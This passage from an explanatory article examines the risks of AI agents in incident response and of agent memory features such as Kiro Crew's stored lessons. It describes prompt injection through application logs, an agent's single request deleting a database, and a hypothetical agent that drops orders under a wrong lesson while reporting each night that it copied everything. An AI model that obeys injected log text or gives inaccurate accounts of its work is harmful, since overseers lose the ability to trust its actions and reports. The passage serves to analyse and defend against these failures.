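
The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it can't repair production through them. Somarouthu adds that 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. That figure is less reassuring than the read-only access, because about one call in 32 still writes something, and a single request was enough to delete the PocketOS database. This agent writes to places like tickets, documentation and draft playbooks, which engineers review. A shared record also stops ten agents that notice the same incident from each filing a ticket.

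This is the maker's account of its own product, and Somarouthu chose the examples. The team runs about 250 unattended investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes, so the Sunday case was typical in length, but these figures don't show whether it was typical in accuracy. If one diagnosis in ten were wrong, engineers would receive about 25 wrong ones a month, each with links to evidence. A good test would have engineers investigate a random sample of alarms before seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two.

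Leaving the decision to a person may also protect less than it seems to. In the slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko (2026) recommends trusting agents with sorting alerts and first analysis, but not with final decisions or risky actions. Budichenko also warns that people rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions and that senior engineers lose their skills by relying on it too much. Both problems seem likely for an engineer who has just woken up and needs to type only one sentence.

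Budichenko also warns of prompt injection through logs, which read-only access doesn't prevent. An attacker can get an application to log a malicious instruction, which the agent then reads while investigating. The agent therefore needs restricted network access too.

LaunchDarkly, a software company, split its alert handling among three Cursor agents that each have a narrow job and communicate through Jira tickets. The company says the trick was to keep them from "confidently doing the wrong thing". The tickets should help with that, since people can read what one agent has written for the next.

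### Errors that memory carries forward

Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Game*, say they built agents with memory because an agent without it has to solve a recurring problem from scratch every time. In the version on the blog of ACM SIGOPS, a society for operating-systems researchers, agents write a report after each failure they resolve, and later sessions start from those reports. A later agent can then begin with a specific suspicion instead of a broad search, though it will start by looking in the wrong place if an old report named the wrong cause.

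The Kiro team had a similar problem. Its agent saves corrections as lessons and adds them to every later session. At one point, the program that saved the lessons accepted whatever text was waiting when a session was interrupted, so it stored raw ticket comments as lessons, and the agent used them in later sessions. The team now checks the format of each lesson and removes bad ones every night. This should keep stray comments out, but a correctly formatted lesson can still be wrong.

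Suppose the owner had chosen the recurring agent and one night told it, "Leave out order 1212. It has no delivery address because I was testing the website." The agent stores a lesson: "Skip orders with no delivery address." It will then also skip orders that customers collect from the shop, because those have no address. If there are three such orders a day at $60 each, the accounts will be missing 90 orders and $5,400 after a month, even though the agent will report each night that it copied everything it was supposed to.

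Such a lesson would carry a lot of weight in Kiro Crew, according to Kiro's *Memory*. Crew saves a lesson when the user asks it to remember something, but it also extracts lessons from ordinary corrections after a session has been idle for three hours. Crew adds them to later sessions under a heading that reads "ALWAYS follow these. They override default behavior." Lessons also take priority over other memories that conflict with them.

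Crew multiplies the relevance score of ordinary memories of past events by *e*^(−0.03*d*), where *d* is their age in days, so the score halves about every 23 days. The documentation describes no such decay for lessons, so the one about addresses would probably remain until somebody deleted it or a newer lesson replaced it. Crew replaces an old lesson when more than half the keywords overlap, so a lesson about changed delivery addresses could wrongly replace one about changed totals.

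Scheduled jobs can carry errors forward even if the agent hasn't stored a lesson. By default, Crew reuses one session for every run of a job, so a wrong assumption from Monday may still be in the context on Tuesday. Kiro recommends a fresh session for jobs that don't need to build on earlier runs.

Sharing the memory spreads both good and bad lessons. In a shared crew, one developer's correction can become a skill for the whole team, according to MarketBeat. Didier Correa, who runs a software engineering centre at the Colombian pension fund manager Protección, told ENTER.CO that this is a big opportunity but needs governance so the agent doesn't learn indiscriminately from what the team does.

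Treating memory like code solves part of the problem. When Kiro launched Crew, it said that its team's engineers review the playbooks their agent drafts, and that Crew's users can inspect, edit or remove lessons and skills. If lessons go through version control, a reviewer can see each one as a change, with its author and the conversation that prompted it. The lesson "Skip orders with no delivery address" is short enough for the bookkeeper to judge, and she would probably object to it. She would be much less likely to find it among 50 lessons a month later.

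Crew can also save a snapshot of its memory and restore it later. As with a rollback, this removes the bad lesson but doesn't add the 90 missing orders to the accounts, and it discards any good lessons learned since. Each run should record which version of the memory it used, so that somebody can list the nights that need repair. Before a lesson that changes what goes into the accounts takes effect, the programmer could also rerun last month's orders on staging with and without it and show the owner the difference.
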